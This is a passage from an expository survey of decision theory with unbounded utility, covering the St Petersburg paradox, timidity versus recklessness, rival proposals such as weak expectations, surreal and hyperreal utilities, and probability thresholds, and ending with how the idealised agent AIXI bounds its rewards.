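The same conflict arises because the St Petersburg gamble is better than each of its possible outcomes. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) extends von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition to mixtures of infinitely many gambles. Under this extended condition, a mixture must improve if we replace some of its parts with better ones and make no part worse. We can treat the St Petersburg gamble as a mixture of its outcomes. If we replace each outcome with the St Petersburg gamble itself, every part improves, so the mixture should improve. But a mixture of identical gambles is just that gamble, so the St Petersburg gamble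 would have to be better than itself.

Infinite utilities do not solve the problem. Russell and Isaacs imagine Lin, who values each extra dollar equally. A ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum. But if true love is also worth more to her than every finite sum, she should not give it up for the ticket, which is certain to pay only a finite amount. So no outcome could be exactly as good as the ticket. This rules out any theory that gives the ticket a utility that some outcome could also have, whether the utilities are real numbers, hyperreals or something more exotic.

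Their condition does not strictly require a bound on utility. Suppose someone always prefers the gamble with the higher probability of a trip to the aquarium and uses the probability of a trip to the park only to break ties. She meets the condition, even though the aquarium is infinitely better than the park for her. The condition forbids an endless series of gambles, each at least twice as good as the one before. The doubling machine's goal produces such a series, so for that machine the condition is as restrictive as a bound.

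### Paying fifty dollars for nothing

These conflicts can cost an agent money. In Russell and Isaacs's story, Lin owns a St Petersburg ticket, *A*. A stranger across town offers to swap it for $100 plus another St Petersburg ticket, *B*, which depends on a different coin. The return taxi fare is $50.

| Lin's plan | What she ends up with |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | Ticket *A* |
| Go and trade | Ticket *B* and $50 |
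| Go and refuse the trade | Ticket *A*, minus $50 |

The tickets have the same odds and prizes, so trading leaves her $50 ahead, and she sets off. At the door she learns that *B*'s coin first landed heads on the fourth flip, so ticket *B* is worth $16. She would now be trading *A* for $116, and *A* is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps *A* and has lost $50. She would have refused the trade after any other result too, because every prize is finite. If a new stranger with a new ticket makes the same offer the next day, she loses another $50.

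This works only if Lin fails to foresee her change of mind, since otherwise she stays at home. Russell and Isaacs add a version for an agent with perfect foresight. The stranger will come unless Lin pays $50 to stop him. If he comes, he will tell her what *A* is worth and then offer to trade *B* for *A* and $100. She knows she will accept, because whatever *A* turns out to be worth, an unresolved ticket is worth more. Beforehand, though, she considers *B* minus $100 worse than *A* minus $50, so she pays him to stay away. She could have let him come and refused the trade, which would have left her with *A* and all her money. This version assumes that she predicts her later choice correctly and cannot commit to a different one.

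If Lin could commit herself to a plan, she would lose nothing in either story. Russell and Isaacs think that relying on commitment amounts to giving up, because decision theory would then guide her only once, when she chooses the plan.

Russell and Isaacs answer both defences that Arntzenius and colleagues offered for agents who suffer such losses. The first defence is that the agent has no best plan to choose. That was true of Eve, but Lin has only three plans, and staying at home is certain to beat the one she carries out. The second is that an agent like Lin merely lacks control over her later self, which would also excuse agents who lose money in finite problems. One of the main arguments for expected utility theory is that agents who violate its conditions can be led into such losses, so this defence undermines the theory it is meant to protect.

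This reply is strong but not conclusive, because there are other arguments for the finite conditions. Russell and Isaacs acknowledge that some of these arguments, such as those based on long-run results, do not obviously extend to infinite gambles.

### Which premise to give up

The most direct way to keep unbounded utility is to apply the principle about matching parts only when there are finitely many parts. Goodsell (2023) does this in *Unbounded Utility* and proves that what remains is consistent. The drawback is behaviour like Lin's. She pays to avoid information, and she would reject advice from a friend who shares all her beliefs and preferences but has seen how *B*'s coin landed.

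Another option is to deny that gambles with the same odds and the same prizes are equally good. Goodsell describes two St Petersburg tickets on the same series of coin tosses, each paying 2ⁿ if the first tails takes *n* tosses. The early ticket starts counting at the first toss and the late ticket at the second. Suppose we learn only that the first tails after the opening toss took *n* further tosses. The late ticket then pays 2ⁿ. The early ticket pays 2 if the opening toss was tails and 2ⁿ⁺¹ if it was heads, an average of 2ⁿ + 1. So the early ticket is better by 1 whatever *n* is, although both tickets offer the same odds of the same prizes.

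In *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane accept that tickets with the same odds and prizes can differ in value, so an agent that follows them has to know more about a gamble than its odds and prizes. This blocks the step in the earlier proof that identifies the new gamble with the old one, but it does not resolve Lin's case. There, each ticket is better than the other given any payout from the other, so the infinite version of the principle about matching parts would still make *A* better than *B* and *B* better than *A*.

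A third group denies that anyone faces a gamble with unbounded prizes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the familiar reason in 1965, that nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell objects that the problem can remain even if the chance of being paid shrinks as the prize grows. For example, if the prizes are 4ⁿ and the bank pays the prize for toss *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ, each possibility still adds 1/2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ × 4ⁿ = 1 to the expected value.

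Frank Hong and Martin Smith, whose work Goodsell discusses, argue instead that we know in advance that a fair coin will not land heads 100 times in a row, and that whatever we know has a probability of 1. If so, no gamble could have unbounded prizes. But seeing tails on the third toss would surely make us more certain that the coin will not land heads every time, which is hard to explain if the probability was already 1.

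One could also accept preferences that run in a circle, but an agent with such preferences can make a series of trades that returns it to where it started, paying at every step. The remaining option is to give up unbounded utility. Savage did this once the consequences of his postulates were clear, and Goodsell names the economist Barry Nalebuff as another who did.

### A choice between timidity and recklessness

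A bound avoids all these contradictions, but it has drawbacks of its own. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

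| Trades accepted | Years of life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.90 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 0.007 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them she is almost certain to die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory leads to one of three conclusions.

A theory is reckless if, for any sure prize and any probability above zero, there is some finite prize that would be better to have with that probability. Under a reckless theory, it is better to trade the certain year, or even a certain million years, for a minute chance of something vast enough. A theory is timid if there is some prize for which no increase, however large, makes up for a slight drop in probability. Under a timid theory, at least one of the devil's trades is not an improvement. If a theory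 is not timid, then for any probability above zero, there is a chain of small trades from certainty down to that probability in which every trade is an improvement. The theory can then avoid recklessness only if the last ticket in such a chain is not better than the first, which means giving up transitivity.

For an agent that maximises expected utility, unbounded utility means recklessness and an upper bound means timidity. But neither the argument nor the next step assumes expected utility. On a reckless theory, there is a prize *x*₁ such that a 1/2 chance of it is better than some given prize, a prize *x*₂ such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than *x*₁, a prize *x*₃ such that a 1/8 chance of it is better than *x*₂, and so on. A gamble that gives these prizes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on is then better than each of its possible outcomes. Replacing expected utility theory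 with another reckless theory therefore doesn't avoid the conflict that Russell and Isaacs describe.

A timid theory can leave utility unbounded and instead give almost no weight to outcomes whose probability is below some very small threshold. But as Beckstead and Thomas point out, creating one life with a probability just above the threshold would then be at least as good as creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it.

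### What a ceiling does to a machine

Suppose the machine's utility for *n* units is 1 − 2^(−*n*/*N*), where *N* is a fixed number. Each additional *N* units halves the gap between the utility and its upper limit of 1. The utility is 0.5 at *N* units, about 0.999 at 10*N*, and about 8 × 10⁻³¹ less than 1 at 100*N*.

A machine with 100*N* units already has almost all the utility it can get, so it would refuse to multiply its stock a trillionfold if doing so carried one chance in 10³⁰ of losing it all.

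Doubts about its own success would also dominate the machine's decisions. Suppose *N* is a million, and the machine thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that its counter is faulty and it has made nothing. It can make either another 100 million units that will last only if the counter is right, or a single unit that will last only if the counter is wrong. The 100 million units add less than 10⁻³⁰ to its expected utility, and the single unit adds about 7 × 10⁻¹³, so the machine makes the single unit. Beckstead and Thomas describe a Utopia with the same problem, where helping a few people in case the history books are forged can count for more than helping everyone alive.

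With this utility function, the machine does at least rank gambles over extra units the same way at 100*N* units as at zero, as long as its existing stock is safe and the size of that stock has no connection with how a gamble turns out. The utility of *n* + *m* units is 1 − 2^(−*n*/*N*) × 2^(−*m*/*N*), so an existing stock of *n* units multiplies all differences in utility between outcomes by the same factor, 2^(−*n*/*N*).

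Lives that exist whatever we do can reverse a timid theory's ranking of two projects if the number of those lives is correlated with whether a project succeeds. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, we can create some lives with a tiny probability, or a trillion times as many with a trillion times that probability. A timid theory may not favour the larger project, because a distant galaxy might contain many lives in exactly the cases where that project would succeed. Beckstead and Thomas find it strange that lives we cannot affect should matter so much.

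The choice of *N* also determines how much risk the machine takes. Suppose it gets a single production run and has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step of building. If it builds for *t* steps, its expected utility is 0.99ᵗ × (1 − 2^(−2ᵗ/*N*)). Without a bound, its expected output of 1.98ᵗ would grow forever and it would have no best plan. With a bound there is always one:

| *N* | Best number of building steps | Units produced | Chance of surviving that long |
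|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 | 8,192 | 88% |
| 1 million | 23 | 8.4 million | 79% |
| 10³⁰ | 103 | about 10³¹ | 36% |
| 10³⁰⁰ | 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | 0.004% |

The last machine has a bounded utility function and will almost certainly break down before it makes anything. A large *N* makes a machine reckless about every quantity it could realistically reach, and a small *N* makes it timid about quantities that its owner may care about. The theorems require only that some bound exist, so they don't help in choosing *N*.

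Goodsell's objection to bounded utility, which goes back to Vann McGee, concerns lives instead of units. Suppose the value of *n* happy lives is already close to the upper limit. A fair coin decides between a world with one happy person and a world where 100*n* babies are born, all but *n* of whom die painlessly. We can either give the one person a chocolate bar in the first world or save all the babies in the second. If utility is bounded and *n* is large enough, the chocolate bar is the better choice, which Goodsell calls ridiculous.

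### Replies from the defenders of a bound

Defenders of a bound can point out that it affects only choices between gambles and never makes fewer lives better than more. On this view, the agent chooses the chocolate bar because of its attitude to risk, not because the bar is worth more than 99*n* lives. Beckstead and Thomas accept that this is coherent, but consider such aversion to risk too extreme to be plausible.

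Another reply concerns the principles behind the objections. The example of the distant galaxy is persuasive because it seems that people we cannot affect should make no difference. But the defender of unbounded utility cannot accept every principle of this kind either. One such principle is that two gambles are equally good if they give each possible person the same chances of the same levels of welfare. Goodsell proves that this principle conflicts with very modest assumptions about gambles if there are infinitely many possible people. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) concludes that the argument from distant places and a similar one are much less compelling once we restrict their principles enough to avoid contradiction. This weakens the case against a bound, though Goodsell designed the chocolate example not to depend on any such principle.

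Some defenders of bounded utility argue that it fits human psychology better. Russell and Isaacs, who quote Sprenger and Heesen's *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations* for this view, reply that decision theory should also cover agents whose desires differ from ours. They also distrust our intuitions about very large numbers, citing an experiment in which people offered to pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000. They use this to discount our reluctance to give up much for tiny chances of vast rewards, but it is just as good a reason to doubt our confidence that the last of the 100*n* lives matters as much as the first.

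A defender can say that the choice of *N* is simply part of what the agent wants, like the walker's utilities of 5, 0 and 10. This answer works for an agent that already has definite preferences about large risks, but it does not help someone who has to decide what those preferences should be.

Russell and Isaacs do not endorse a bound, and write that they are not sure what to think. They see nothing wrong with Methuselah preferring any chance, however small, of enough extra years to a sure dollar, though they admit that their principle rules this preference out. But acting on it can draw him into the same losing trades as Lin.

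## Attempts to keep unbounded utility

Anyone who keeps unbounded utility has to give up something else. Some theories limit the beliefs an agent may hold. Others compare gambles without giving each one a value, allow infinite values, or ignore very unlikely outcomes.

We can try each approach on the machine that keeps doubling its capacity until its owner sends a single order. Suppose the machine can retool before it starts. If it retools and the order comes after only one step, it makes nothing because the retooling isn't finished. If the order comes later, it makes three more units than it would have without retooling.

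| Order comes after | Probability | Plain plan | Retooling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1/2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 steps | 1/4 | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| 3 steps | 1/8 | 8 | 11 | +3 |
| 4 steps | 1/16 | 16 | 19 | +3 |

Both plans have infinite expected output, so expected utility cannot rank them. But retooling lowers output by two units half the time and raises it by three the other half, which looks like an average gain of half a unit.

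### Beliefs that keep expectations finite

An agent with unbounded utility can use ordinary expected utility theory if it considers very good outcomes unlikely enough. Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 2/3 to an order after one step, 2/9 after two, 2/27 after three, and so on. The plain plan has an expected output of 4 units and retooling has 3.67, so the machine should keep the plain plan. But this reverses the earlier result only because the machine now assigns a higher probability to an early order, and it may have no evidence about its owner that supports the new probabilities.

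Observing an event that had positive probability cannot turn a finite expectation into an infinite one. If the expected output is 4 and the machine observes an event that had probability 1/10, the new expected output is at most 40. Mixing finitely many gambles with finite expectations also gives a finite expectation, because an average of finitely many finite numbers is finite.

A mixture of infinitely many gambles can have an infinite expected value even when each gamble's expected value is finite, and ordinary ignorance can produce such a mixture. *Evaluating the Infinite* gives the example of something that has the same chance of ending at every moment, when we don't know how low that chance is. Suppose a machine makes one unit per step until it breaks down. If its chance of breaking down at each step is 1/4, it lasts four steps on average, and any other chance above zero also gives a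 finite average. Now suppose we assign probability 1/2 to the chance being 1/2, 1/4 to its being 1/4, 1/8 to its being 1/8, and so on. The average lifetimes are 2, 4, 8 and so on, so each possibility adds 1 to the expected output, which is therefore infinite.

Surviving a thousand steps would not make the expectation finite, because it makes low chances of breakdown more probable. Seeing another machine of the same type break down would make it finite, because it multiplies the probability of each possible chance of breakdown by a factor proportional to that chance, and the sum then converges.

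A further problem is that new options can make an expectation infinite. With the probabilities 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on, the doubling plan has a finite expectation. If the machine discovers how to triple its capacity at each step, its expected output is 3 × 2/3 + 9 × 2/9 + 27 × 2/27 + … = 2 + 2 + 2 + …, which is infinite. Goodsell makes a similar point with a dart. Unless the dart is certain to hit one of finitely many points, the board contains infinitely many separate regions that each have some chance of being hit. A gamble that pays 1 divided by the probability of the region hit then has an infinite expectation. The restriction therefore has to cover which gambles the agent thinks it could face, as well as how they might turn out.

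The restriction also has consequences for physics. If utility rises in proportion to the number of happy lives, the restriction requires the expected number of happy lives in the universe to be finite. Goodsell compares this with the total mass of gold. Whether the expected mass of gold is finite is a question for physicists, and decision theory is unlikely to settle it.

### Comparing gambles without pricing them

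In 2008 the philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed relative expectation theory, which ranks two gambles by the expected value of their differences, a method Wakker had found promising. For the machine this gives 1/2 × (−2) + 1/2 × 3 = 0.5, so retooling is better.

This works because the same order decides the result of both plans. Two St Petersburg tickets on different coins have no such connection. The first ticket's prize can be far above or far below the second's, and the positive and negative differences each have an infinite expectation. The theory therefore does not rank the tickets, even though they offer the same prizes at the same odds.

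Kenny Easwaran's proposal, also from 2008, assigns a value to some of the troublesome gambles. As Goodsell describes it, we limit all gains and losses to some cap, work out the expected value, and then raise the cap. If this value approaches a limit, and the chance of a payoff beyond the cap shrinks faster than the cap grows, that limit is the gamble's weak expectation. The name refers to the weak law of large numbers, because someone who plays such a gamble often enough will very probably receive an average payoff close to its weak expectation.

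The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of about 0.69, so it is better than a sure 50 cents. But a gamble in which a fair coin decides whether the player wins or loses a St Petersburg prize has no weak expectation, because doubling the cap only roughly halves the chance of a payoff beyond it. This is true even though the gamble's capped expected value is zero at every cap, which suggests that it is worth nothing. The machine's two plans also have no weak expectation, because their capped values increase without limit.

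### Dominance against an uncertain background

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) starts from the principle, which almost everyone accepts, that a rational agent should reject any stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. By itself, this rule is very weak. It does not rank a sure unit of value against an even chance of three units or none, because the sure unit is more likely to give at least one unit and the gamble is more likely to give at least three.

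Tarsney observes that someone who cares about the total value in the world doesn't know how much value there is already. This background total is independent of the choice, but adding it to both options can make one of them dominant. Suppose the background total is equally likely to be above or below zero, and the chance that it is at least *x* units above zero is 1/2 × 2^(−*x*/10), which halves with every 10 units. The chances below zero are the same.

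| Chance of a total of at least | Sure unit | Even chance of three units |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| 0 | 53.3% | 54.7% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| 3 | 43.5% | 45.3% |
| 20 | 13.4% | 13.9% |

The gamble now has the better chance at every level, including levels between and beyond the rows shown, so the agent should take it. Without the background, the agent could have chosen either option.

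Tarsney proves that an option with a higher expected value always becomes dominant given enough background uncertainty. He also proves that more uncertainty is needed when the advantage depends on a small probability of a huge payoff. With backgrounds of the shape used here, the even chance of three units dominates the sure unit as long as the background chances take at least 1.4 units to halve. A one-in-a-million chance of two million units has a higher expected value than the even chance of three, but it dominates the sure unit only if the background chances take at least about 870,000 units to halve. Tarsney considers it an advantage that his theory requires agents to take ordinary good risks but often leaves them free to refuse extreme long shots, including the St Petersburg gamble.

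A drawback of this approach is that its advice to the machine depends on how uncertain the machine is about units it cannot affect. Without a background, neither plan dominates. The plain plan is certain to yield at least one unit, while retooling has only a 50% chance of doing so, but retooling has a 50% chance of yielding at least seven units, compared with 25% for the plain plan. With the background from the table, the plans remain unranked, but retooling dominates if the chances halve every 20 units instead of every 10. If the machine cares only about its own output and knows its present stock, it has no background uncertainty, so the approach recommends neither plan. Tarsney concedes that it seems implausible for such uncertainty to change what an agent must do, but defends this implication.

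### Goodsell's axioms

Goodsell regards proposals such as Colyvan's and Easwaran's as plausible but not basic enough to be starting points. His theory begins with axioms close to Savage's. The agent ranks every pair of gambles, has unbounded utility, and obeys stochastic dominance. When comparing two gambles, it ignores any part that is equally good in both. He gives up the principle about infinitely many matching parts that led to the contradictions.

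His consistency proof first constructs a ranking that meets every axiom except the requirement to rank all pairs. The ranking caps gains and losses, as in Easwaran's proposal, but does not require the capped values to approach a limit. One gamble is at least as good as another if its capped expected value is at least as high for every cap beyond some point. With a cap of 1,024 units, the plain plan has a value of 11 and retooling 11.49. As the cap rises, both values grow without limit and retooling's lead approaches 0.5, so retooling is better.

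The option with the higher capped value can also keep changing as the cap rises. Consider a game in which the player loses 2, wins 4, loses 8, wins 16 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. At caps of 2, 4, 8 and 16, its capped values are −2/3, −1/3, −2/3 and −1/3, and they continue to alternate. This ranking cannot compare the game with a sure loss of 0.5, because the game's capped value is alternately below and above −0.5. The table shows which pairs each method leaves unranked.

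| Pair | Relative expectation | Weak expectation | Dominance without background | Capped values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retooling or plain plan | retooling | unranked | unranked | retooling |
| St Petersburg tickets on different coins | unranked | unranked | equal | equal |
| Pasadena game or a sure 0.5 | unranked | Pasadena | unranked | Pasadena |
| Alternating game or a sure loss of 0.5 | unranked | unranked | unranked | unranked |

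Goodsell proves that the ranking can be completed without violating the axioms, but there are many ways to complete it. The axioms require the agent to prefer the alternating game, prefer the sure loss, or be indifferent between them, but they do not determine which.

He then considers adding a symmetry principle. If we multiply all the utilities in two gambles by the same negative number, the ranking should reverse, since every gain becomes a loss. This settles the value of the alternating game:

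1. The game is the same as an even chance of losing 2 or playing a second game, in which every payoff of the original is multiplied by −2. The second game wins 4 with probability 1/2, loses 8 with probability 1/4, and so on.

2. Suppose the original game is better than a sure loss of 0.5. Multiplying both by −2 reverses the ranking, so the second game is worse than a sure gain of 1.

3. The original game is then worse than an even chance of losing 2 or gaining 1, which is worth −0.5. This contradicts the supposition.

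4. Supposing that the game is worse than a sure loss of 0.5 leads to a contradiction in the same way. The agent ranks every pair, so the game must be exactly as good as losing 0.5.

With a further continuity condition, the Pasadena game has a value of 0.69, the same as its weak expectation. Goodsell shows that the symmetry principle is consistent with his axioms but does not follow from them.

Apart from the behaviour like Lin's that comes with giving up the infinite principle, the main defect of the axioms is that they imply little about infinite gambles. Suppose a gamble gives *n* units with probability 1/2ⁿ. Its expected utility is 2, but every capped value is below 2, so the capped ranking places it below a sure 2. The axioms permit this. Goodsell thinks we should be wary of insisting on expected utility even when it is finite, as it is here, because the most natural argument for it relies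 on the principle he has rejected.

The axioms also imply that doubling a gamble's prizes need not double its value. A half chance of a St Petersburg ticket with doubled prizes pays 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, and nothing with probability 1/2. The original ticket is the same except that it pays 2 instead of nothing. The half chance is therefore worse than the original ticket, but the two would be equally good if doubling the prizes doubled the ticket's value.

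### Utilities on a larger number scale

In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) attribute the problem to the number system instead of the axioms. If ∞ stands for every infinite utility, adding to it changes nothing and subtracting it from itself is undefined. They use the surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in the 1970s. Each surreal number is built from a left set and a right set of earlier numbers, and it is larger than everything in the left set and smaller than everything in the right set. Two empty sets give 0, and a left set containing only 0 with an empty right set gives 1. All the whole numbers on the left with nothing on the right give an infinite number, ω (omega). All the whole numbers on the left with ω on the right give ω − 1, which is smaller than ω but still infinite.

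Suppose a fair coin decides whether the machine runs forever or stops early, and running forever has a utility of ω. If the machine stops early, it leaves nothing behind under one plan and 10,000 units of utility under another. Both plans have infinite expected utility on the usual scale. On the surreal scale, their expected utilities are 0.5ω and 0.5ω + 5,000, so the second plan is better. The surreal scale also handles infinite losses. A 90% chance of gaining ω and a 10% chance of losing ω has an expected utility of 0.8ω, and if the chances are even, the expected utility is 0.

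These values break von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, because any ordinary chance of ω, however small, is better than one unit. Chen and Rubio restore the condition by allowing infinitely small probabilities, so that a 1/ω chance of gaining ω is worth exactly one unit. To show what such a probability could mean, they describe someone who accepts a free ticket in a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets but would not pay anything for it. They also prove a version of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem with surreal utilities.

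However, their theory covers only finitely many states, so it does not apply to the St Petersburg gamble or to the choice between retooling and the plain plan, where the order can come after any number of steps.

The philosopher Toby Ord's method in *Evaluating the Infinite* is designed for sums with infinitely many parts. It uses the hyperreal numbers, each of which we can describe by an endless list of ordinary numbers. To value an endless sum, we list its running totals:

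- The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3 and so on. This list defines ω.
- The running totals of 2 + 2 + 2 + … are 2, 4, 6 and so on. Each entry is twice the matching entry in the first list, so the value is 2ω.
- If the machine builds for one step and then makes two units per step, its running totals are 0, 2, 4 and so on. Each entry is 2 less than in the second list, so the value is 2ω − 2.

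The last plan is therefore ω − 2 units better than making one unit per step. If the machine makes one unit only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the total is about the square root of ω, which is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. Ord uses this method to reassess the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1979 suggestion that a civilisation could live forever on finite energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods. The total value of such a future might be only about the logarithm of ω, far less than that of a civilisation that flourished at every moment.

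The difficulty is deciding when two lists describe the same number. They always do if they differ at only finitely many positions. But some lists agree at every odd position and differ at every even one, so the method needs a rule about which positions count. For every set of positions, the rule must treat either that set or the remaining positions as decisive, and these choices must be consistent. Mathematicians call such a rule a free ultrafilter. Its existence depends on the Axiom of Choice, and nobody can fully specify one.

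For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, the choice of rule determines even whether the value is positive or negative. The running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. At the odd positions they match the list 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and so on, which has the value ω/2 + 1/2. At the even positions they match −0.5, −1, −1.5, −2 and so on, which has the value −ω/2. The sum is therefore infinitely good if the rule makes the odd positions decisive and infinitely bad if it makes the even ones decisive. Ord accepts only claims that hold under every rule, such as the claim that adding 7 to one term raises the value by exactly 7. With this restriction, the method ranks streams exactly as overtaking does, but it also gives the size of the difference between them.

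A further problem is that a gamble's value can depend on the order in which we add up its possible outcomes. If we add the St Petersburg prizes by the number of tosses, each toss contributes 1 and the total is ω. Ord instead goes through possible prizes of 1, 2, 3, 4 units and so on. Only prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on contribute, so the sum is 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + …, which is the base-2 logarithm of ω, rounded down. On the first calculation, the St Petersburg gamble is worth a million times as much as a one-in-a-million chance of one unit per step forever, but on the second, that chance is worth infinitely more than the gamble.

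The sequence in which we add up the possibilities also matters for the machine's plans. If we add them up by when the order comes, the plain plan is worth ω and retooling is worth ω + 1/2, apart from an infinitely small difference, so retooling is better under every rule. If we add them up by the size of the output, the plain plan is briefly ahead at each power of two. At 1,024 units, for example, the plain plan's running total rises to 10, while retooling's is still 9.49. Retooling's matching output comes at 1,027 units, which raises its total to 10.50 and puts it ahead again. An ultrafilter can make either kind of position decisive, so which plan is better now depends on which ultrafilter we choose.

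Ord acknowledges both this dependence and the objection that no fixed outcome can be as good as a St Petersburg ticket. He suggests a different way of adding up gambles, which goes through the probabilities from the worst outcome to the best, but leaves it for further work. Combining different dimensions is also a problem, because two streams can get the same total even though one is better at every step. If each step of an endless future were worth ω, multiplying would give a total of ω². A stream worth 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on also has the value ω², because its running totals are 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, yet each of its steps is worth less than ω.

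### Ignoring small probabilities

The fourth approach ignores any outcome with a probability below a set threshold. With a threshold of one in 1,000, the machine ignores orders after ten or more steps, since an order after exactly ten steps has a probability of 1/1,024. The plain plan is then worth 9 units and retooling is worth 9.49, so the machine retools.

Ignoring outcomes whose probability is below a threshold gives a finite value to gambles like the St Petersburg, but the value depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose a machine can have 100 units of utility for certain or a 1-in-500 chance of a million. The chance is above the threshold and has an expected value of 2,000 units, so the machine takes it. Suppose instead that the million units would come in one of four colours with equal probability. Each colour has a probability of 1 in 2,000, which is below the threshold,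 so the machine ignores all four and takes the 100 units, even if colour makes no difference to its utility.

We could repair the rule by disregarding the best outcomes only up to a *combined* probability of one in 1,000. This solves the colour problem but not a similar one with mixtures. Suppose the machine can choose between a sure 100 units and a 1-in-500 chance of a million. It disregards half of that chance, but the other half is still worth 1,000 units, so it prefers the gamble. Now suppose it will get this choice only if two fair coins both land heads, and will get nothing otherwise. Before the tosses, planning to take the sure 100 gives it a 1-in-4 chance of 100 units, while planning to gamble gives it a 1-in-2,000 chance of a million. It disregards the second chance entirely and plans to take the 100 units. If both coins land heads, it switches to the gamble, although it has learned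 nothing new about either prize.

Repeated risks cause another reversal. A machine that evaluates each step separately ignores a 1-in-2,000 chance of breaking down at each step, but its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is below 1%. It could avoid the reversal by evaluating whole plans, as long as it knows how many steps belong to a plan.

The original threshold also makes the machine indifferent to some clear improvements. A change that adds 1,000 units whenever the order comes after ten steps or more does not affect its choice, even though the change has no downside and a 1-in-512 chance of helping. The philosopher Nicholas Smith proposed a theory of this type in 2014. Goodsell reports that Smith is one of the few who question even the principle that an option is better if it is certain to give a better outcome.

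### Finer comparisons and the stopping problem

None of the finer rankings gives the doubling machine a best time to stop. A single production run stopped at time t yields 2ᵗ units, which is a finite number. The surreal and hyperreal scales keep finite numbers in their usual order, so stopping later always yields more. *Evaluating the Infinite* says that its method is not meant to solve such problems of choice.

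The method does help the machine compare plans with infinite totals. Suppose it builds for some number of steps and then produces forever.

| Steps of building | Units per step afterwards | Hyperreal total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ω |
| 1 | 2 | 2ω − 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4ω − 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8ω − 24 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024ω − 10,240 |

The hyperreal totals rank these plans strictly, but building for one more step is always better, so there is again no best plan.

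Stochastic dominance does not help a machine that stops at random either, because a lower nonzero chance of stopping at each step always dominates a higher one.

A probability threshold can produce a best stopping time, but the choice of threshold determines that time. Suppose the machine has a single production run and a 1% chance of breaking down at each step. With a threshold of one in 1,000, the best plan is to build for 687 steps, after which the machine's chance of surviving would fall below the threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, it is to build for 1,374 steps.

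Restricting the machine's beliefs guarantees a best stopping time if the restriction is strong enough. One sufficient restriction is that the expected output must be finite even for an ideal plan, in which the machine foresees its breakdown and produces at the last possible moment. The probability of surviving *t* steps must then shrink faster than 2ᵗ grows. The expected yield of stopping at step *t* falls towards zero as *t* increases, so some stopping time is best. Requiring a finite expectation only for the plans the machine can actually carry out is too weak. With a steady 1% risk of breakdown at each step, every stopping time has a finite expected yield, but none is best. A restriction that guarantees a best stopping time must therefore rule out belief in a steady 1% risk.

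## A learning agent that considers every computable world

An agent that rules out troublesome worlds in advance may live in one of them. AIXI, an idealised agent from Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), considers every world that a computer program could simulate. It starts with no knowledge of its environment and learns by discarding the programs that do not fit what it observes.

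### How AIXI chooses

In each cycle, the agent acts and the environment returns a perception, which includes a reward. AIXI treats every program that could generate these perceptions as a hypothesis. A program of *l* bits has a weight of 2⁻ˡ, which makes simpler worlds more probable, as in the theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. AIXI drops every program that contradicts its observations, calculates the weighted average of future reward for each policy, and takes the first action of the policy with the highest average.

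Suppose only two programs still fit. In the first, which is 20 bits long, a lever gives a reward of 1 in every cycle and a button gives nothing. In the second, which is 23 bits long, the lever gives nothing and the button gives 5. The first program has 8 times the weight of the second, so the lever has an expected reward of 8/9 in the next cycle and the button 5/9. AIXI pulls the lever. If the lever gives nothing, only the longer program is left, and AIXI presses the button from then on.

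No machine could run this calculation in full. According to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), AIXI is more a formal definition than an algorithm because it is only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce better and better approximations but cannot compute how accurate they are. Hutter also designed a version that considers only policies of up to *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per cycle. It needs about *t* × 2ˡ steps, or about 10³⁰ × *t* when *l* = 100. AIXI remains useful as a standard of comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how its optimality underlies the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of machine intelligence.

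AIXI's expected total reward is finite because Hutter gives the agent a finite number of cycles and bounded rewards. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) explains that without a last cycle, the best policy might not approach any limit. For an agent with an unknown lifetime, he suggests rewards between 0 and 1 whose weights fall exponentially, which also bounds the total.

Hutter was not satisfied with either method, because someone has to pick the lifetime or the discount rate. He also considered an agent that looks as far ahead as it has already lived, since people seldom plan further ahead than that. But Lattimore and Hutter's later theorem implies that such an agent can abandon its own plans. At age 10, it ignores a reward due at age 25, but at age 20 it gives that reward full weight.

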